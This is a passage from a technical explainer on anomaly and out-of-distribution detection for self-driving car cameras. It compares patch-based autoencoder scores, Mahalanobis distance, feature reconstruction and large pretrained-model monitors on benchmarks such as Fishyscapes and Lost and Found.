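| Inlier with one badly copied treetop patch, at 0.006 | 0.00105 | 0.0060 | 0.0027 |
| Inlier in poor light, with every patch at 0.0012 | 0.00120 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Outlier with an object in three patches, each at 0.005 | 0.00112 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

The mean is highest for the poorly lit scene, and the maximum is highest for the treetop. Only the top-3 score ranks the outlier first, because the object happens to cover three patches. If the object were farther away and covered only one patch, still with an error of 0.005, its top-3 score would fall to 0.0023, below the treetop's.

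Patch size involves a similar compromise. SMIRK's image contains about 350 patches of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total). A figure 25 metres away covers about 1,120 pixels but spreads over several patches, while one 80 metres away covers about 110 pixels and fills at most about a tenth of a patch. The distant figure would fill more of a smaller patch, but smaller patches would have noisier errors and there would be more of them to test. Overlapping the patches makes it more likely that one fits the object well, but requires even more tests.

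A patch-based score can also use the encoder's compressed values instead of reconstruction errors. In the radar experiment by Kahya and colleagues, the best score combined these values from the four patches and reached an AUROC of 0.907. Removing the decoder, which this score doesn't need, reduced the program to 641 kilobytes. But the formula adds up the compressed values before calculating the score, so it can dilute a local anomaly just as averaging the errors does.

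### The price of many tests

The maximum score gives every patch a chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose each patch of a normal image has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, and the m patches are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p at 0.1%, this gives:

| Patches | Normal images with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
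| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

To limit false alarms to 1% of images with 1,000 patches, the false-alarm rate per patch, p, has to fall to about 0.001%. If patch errors follow a normal distribution, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above the average. An object that raises one patch's error by 4 standard deviations would exceed the lower threshold 82% of the time, but the higher one only about 40%. An object that raises it by 6 standard deviations would still exceed the higher threshold about 96% of the time. Testing many patches therefore mainly reduces the detection of faint objects.

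Real patches are not independent. Neighbouring patches often contain parts of the same tree, so their false alarms tend to occur in the same images, and fewer images have one than the formula predicts. If all 1,000 patches always exceeded the threshold together, only 0.1% of normal images would have a false alarm.

Engineers can avoid estimating the correlations between patches by taking the largest patch error in each normal image and setting the threshold from those maxima, for example at their 99th percentile. This accounts for correlated patches and occasional very large errors, provided the images cover the conditions in which the car will drive. A single threshold still may not suit every part of the image, because patches along a line of trees usually have higher errors than patches of bare road. Dividing each patch's error by the usual error at that position would help if the camera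 always sees roughly the same layout.

### Road obstacles and pixel-level benchmarks

Checking only the road reduces the number of tests, the dilution of local errors and the variation in the background, such as treetops. *Road anomaly detection by partial image reconstruction with segmentation coupling* (Vojir, Šipka and colleagues, 2021), cited by Keser and colleagues, describes a network that learns to rebuild the road surface from a small bottleneck. A poor copy within the road area therefore suggests an obstacle. The method combines this local error with the output of a semantic segmentation network. It is less suited to finding a deer on the verge that may be about to cross.

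SynBoost, also from 2021, rebuilds the image from the segmentation network's class labels. If the segmentation network labels a crate as road, the rebuilt image shows road there, and another network compares it with the original. The class labels act as a very narrow bottleneck that cannot store the appearance of an unknown object. But the rebuilt image also gets many harmless details wrong, and the comparison has to ignore them.

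Researchers compare such methods on public benchmarks that mark every anomalous pixel. Fishyscapes includes both artificially inserted objects and real ones from a collection called Lost and Found. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are part of the original photographs and fall outside the 19 standard classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of German street images.

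*OoDDINO* (2025) compares nine methods on Fishyscapes. Only one of them, SynBoost, rebuilds the image. The following table gives results for four of the nine on the real objects. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. The false-positive column gives the share of normal pixels flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

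| Method | Average precision | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (2017) | 40.3% | 10.4% | 0.908 |
| SynBoost (2021) | 60.6% | 31.0% | 0.962 |
| RPL (2023) | 70.6% | 2.5% | 0.994 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 93.1% | 0.06% | 0.994 |

SynBoost had the highest average precision of the methods published up to 2021, but it is now more than 30 percentage points behind OoDDINO, which builds on RPL. RPL finds unfamiliar pixels with a segmentation network, without rebuilding the image. In 2026, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* also improved on a segmentation method, Mask2Anomaly, raising the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, by 6.4 points on RoadAnomaly21.

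SynBoost's AUROC of 0.962 and OoDDINO's of 0.994 look close, but the methods differ much more in practice because anomalous pixels are so rare. If an object covers 0.3% of an image and each method's threshold is set to catch 95% of the object's pixels, SynBoost would mark 31% of the image as anomalous, and fewer than 1% of the marked pixels would belong to the object. With OoDDINO, about 83% of the marked pixels would belong to the object.

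Keser and colleagues argue that pixel-level methods still raise too many false alarms to serve as monitors on their own. They show Mask2Anomaly flagging parts of normal scenes as anomalous, and they attribute the problem to the number of pixels a method must classify correctly. They add that these methods typically need supervision during training and perform worse in scenes unlike their training data. A car may therefore need another monitor to judge when its pixel-level monitor is reliable.

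### Distance in the bottleneck

An autoencoder can copy an outlier perfectly and still give it unusual bottleneck values. In the earlier diagonal-line example, the bottleneck value was 100 for the point (100, 100) and 1 to 3 for the training points.

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* adds this information to the score:

novelty(x) = α · M(z) + β · E(x)

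Here E(x) is the reconstruction error, z is the list of bottleneck values, and M(z) is their Mahalanobis distance from the training images:

M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The vector μ contains the average bottleneck values of the training images, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how those values vary, individually and together. With a single bottleneck value, M is how many standard deviations an image's value is from the average. If the training points on the line are evenly spread, their standard deviation is about 0.58, and (100, 100) is about 170 standard deviations away.

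The weights α and β put the two parts on a common scale. Each is 1 divided by the standard deviation of its part on held-out inliers, so the method needs no examples of outliers.

The paper tested this on handwritten digits. It trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and used the other nine as outliers. For each digit, it compared the methods at the bottleneck size where plain reconstruction error worked best.

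| Inlier digit | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC with distance added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.836 |

The AUROC rose for eight of the ten digits. It fell slightly for the digit 1, where it was already 0.999, and sharply for the digit 5, whose autoencoder had only two bottleneck values.

The distance helped most at moderate bottleneck sizes. With the digit 2 as the inlier, adding the distance raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937 at 64 bottleneck values, but lowered it from 0.652 to 0.599 at 798 values. A detector that uses the distance therefore still needs a suitable bottleneck size.

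This score addresses the problem of autoencoders accurately reconstructing images far from the training data, but it does not address dilution. An autoencoder that compresses a whole street scene uses the same bottleneck for the road, the sky and the object, so a small object may change the bottleneck values very little. The digit tests did not examine this problem, because the outlier was the main content of the picture.

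### Mahalanobis distance in many dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable when the bottleneck or feature list is long. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) traces this to the covariance matrix. With 2,000 features, engineers have to estimate about two million different numbers in the matrix from the training data. If they have too few images, they underestimate the variance in some directions. Dividing by these underestimated variances exaggerates the distance of every new point, including inliers.

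A standard formula for normally distributed data shows the size of the effect. With n training points and d dimensions, the average squared distance is d for the training points themselves, but roughly

d · n / (n − d)

for new inliers. For 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, this means a typical distance of 45 for the training points and 58 for new inliers. With 20,000 training points, the distance of new inliers falls to 47. The simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues agree with this. They conclude that outliers were recognisable only beyond a distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, and about 50 with 20,000.

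They also simulated detection directly, using two classes of inliers, with outliers placed a fixed distance away. In 2,000 dimensions, with 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5, while the local outlier factor, which needs no covariance matrix, stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis score came much closer to the local outlier factor. The test with 1,000 points per class is extreme, because it had only as many training points in total as dimensions.

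Simpler versions of the distance need fewer estimates. One ignores correlations between features, and another uses a single matrix for all classes. Maciejewski and colleagues found that no version was best on every set of real images, and that plain Euclidean distance was sometimes best.

High dimensionality does harm here even though no feature is irrelevant and no object is small. The difficulty is close to the one Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality", because it comes from estimating too much from too little data. It would also affect a Mahalanobis score on SMIRK's 1,024 bottleneck values. The development data contain roughly a hundred training images for each of those values, but many are nearly identical frames from the same scripted runs, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent images would.

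### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

A pixel autoencoder must reproduce details that have nothing to do with whether an object is familiar. Zhou therefore reconstructs features taken from the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier. These features retain the information the classifier uses to recognise the image and discard much of the rest.

Zhou's design keeps the classifier fixed and adds a small encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces the features to one value per class and then applies a softmax. The first decoder rebuilds the features from the class values, and the second rebuilds the class values from the softmax output. An image counts as familiar if the reconstructions are accurate and one class has a very high softmax value. The softmax condition is meant to catch outliers that the decoders reconstruct well.

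When Zhou modified an existing autoencoder detector one step at a time, simply replacing pixels with features made detection much worse. The inliers were the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and the outliers were crops from two other photograph collections.

| Version | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild pixels | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Rebuild features | 0.367 | 0.075 |
| Rebuild features, error divided by feature length | 0.986 | 0.981 |
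| Full method | 0.994 | 0.990 |

The drop occurs because classifiers tend to produce smaller feature values for unfamiliar images, and smaller values usually lead to smaller errors. Each list of features can be treated as an arrow. Suppose an inlier's arrow has length 10 and its copy is off by 20% of that length, while an outlier's arrow has length 4 and its copy is off by 40%. The absolute errors are 2 and 1.6, so the inlier is wrongly scored as less familiar. Dividing each error by the length of its arrow gives 0.2 and 0.4, so the outlier correctly gets the higher score.

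The method works best with classifiers that are very confident on familiar images. To increase that confidence, Zhou trained them without weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large weights. This lowered one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78% to 77% and another's from 77% to 72%. In a car, a better outlier score might not justify losing five percentage points of accuracy.

Another option is to keep the pixel autoencoder and change only the comparison. *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) feeds both the image and its copy into a classifier and measures how far apart their features are. It adds this to the distance between the image's features and the nearest known class. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average share of outliers missed at 5% false alarms by up to 9.8% compared with the best earlier method.

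Jiang and colleagues found that outliers with plain content still tended to have smaller errors than inliers, even when features were compared. They therefore measure complexity by compressed size, as Serrà and colleagues did. They halve the weight of the reconstruction error for images about as complex as the inliers and keep the full weight for images that are unusually simple or complex. This widens the gap between inliers and images of house numbers, but it cannot help with outliers of ordinary complexity.

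Rausch and colleagues compare a classifier's output for the image with its output for the autoencoder's copy. This could separate the two similar pictures in their zebra-crossing example. They trained on images of seven of the ten handwritten digits and used images of the other three digits and nine letters as outliers. Their score detected every outlier, while plain reconstruction error missed many.

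Such a score is high only if the classifier's output differs between the image and its reconstruction. If the autoencoder reconstructs a picture of a crate as bare road, and a pedestrian detector detects no person in either image, the crate gets a low score despite the large pixel error.

### Monitors built on large pretrained models

Features can also come from a network other than the car's own. Keser and colleagues' benchmark used four large image models, including CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description. Each model turned every driving image into a list of features (512 to 1,536 for the best versions), and a second model estimated how common such a list was in the training data.

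Their most successful second model was a normalising flow, a reversible network that transforms the features until they roughly follow a normal distribution. Because each step is reversible, the program can calculate how densely the training images lie around a new one without rebuilding the image.

The tables below give the share of outliers missed at a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of the inliers. The first table covers image-wide changes. Both models used a normalising flow. The inliers were mostly validation images from Cityscapes, but for the real weather and night scenes they were clear-weather images from another collection, ACDC.

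| Image-wide change | Missed, Grounding DINO | Missed, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

Strong changes were easier to detect than weak ones. The real rain images show wet streets, often without drops on the lens, and Grounding DINO missed about a third of these images. Results on artificial rain were therefore a poor guide to results on real rain.

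The second table covers unfamiliar objects. Lost and Found contains real hazards on German streets, such as cargo, and Bravo-Synobj contains artificial objects inserted into Cityscapes images.

| Detector | AUROC, real objects | Missed | AUROC, inserted objects | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 16% | 0.99 | 2% |
| CLIP | 0.88 | 37% | 0.94 | 43% |
| Same design as Grounding DINO's image network, trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 44% | 0.91 | 53% |
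| GradNorm, using the car's segmentation network | 0.80 | 43% | 0.45 | 94% |

Training on more varied data and tasks seems to have helped, because the network design and flow were the same in the third row as in the first. GradNorm measures how strongly the segmentation network's weights would have to change in response to an image. It detected thick fog very well (AUROC 0.98) but did slightly worse than chance on inserted objects.

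Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders with bottlenecks of 128 to 1,024 values on Cityscapes, and fed those values to the same five kinds of second model. On real objects, the AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. On artificial rain, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.63, while Grounding DINO scored about 1. According to the paper's text, every configuration missed more than 65% of outliers, but its table includes one result of 56%.

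This comparison used the autoencoders only to produce features and did not test their reconstruction error. The same autoencoders may do better when scored by reconstruction error, since Mosin and colleagues got better peak results from it than from bottleneck values on simulated highways. The comparison does show that learning to copy street images produced much less useful features than large-scale training did.

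The large models are slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version of Grounding DINO's image network processed 16 full-resolution images a second, and the CLIP version in the tables processed 31. A car's computer may have less capacity and must also run the rest of the perception system. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or shrinking the images, though shrinking could make small objects harder to find.

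It is also unclear how much these monitors react to the objects themselves. They describe the whole image with one list of features, so the rest of the image could still dilute an object's effect. Lost and Found shows different streets from Cityscapes, and a monitor could detect that difference even if the road were empty. The near-perfect results on another collection, RoadObstacle21, may have the same explanation, because its scenes also differ from Cityscapes in more than the obstacles.

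Inserted objects are a better test because the streets are the same, but the editing may leave traces that a network can detect. Photographing the same street with and without an obstacle would show how much the obstacle alone changes the score.
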